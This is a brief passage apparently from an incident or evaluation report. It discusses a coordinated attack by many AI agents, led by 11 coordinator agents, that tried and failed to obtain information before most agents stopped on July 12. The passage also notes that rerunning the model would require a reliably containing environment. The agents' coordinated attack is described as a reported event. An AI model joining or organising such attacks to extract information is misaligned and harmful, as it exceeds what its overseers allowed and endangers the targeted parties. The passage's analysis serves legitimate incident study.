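Something like this happened by accident. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents, including all 11 coordinators, stopped running at about the same time, and activity on the board then fell sharply. This does not show that the attack depended on the coordinators, because many ordinary participants stopped with them and the attack had already failed to produce the information the agents wanted. A replay could remove only the coordinators, but METR could not try this without access to HPIM. OpenAI would first have to let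 someone run the model again in an environment that reliably contained it.
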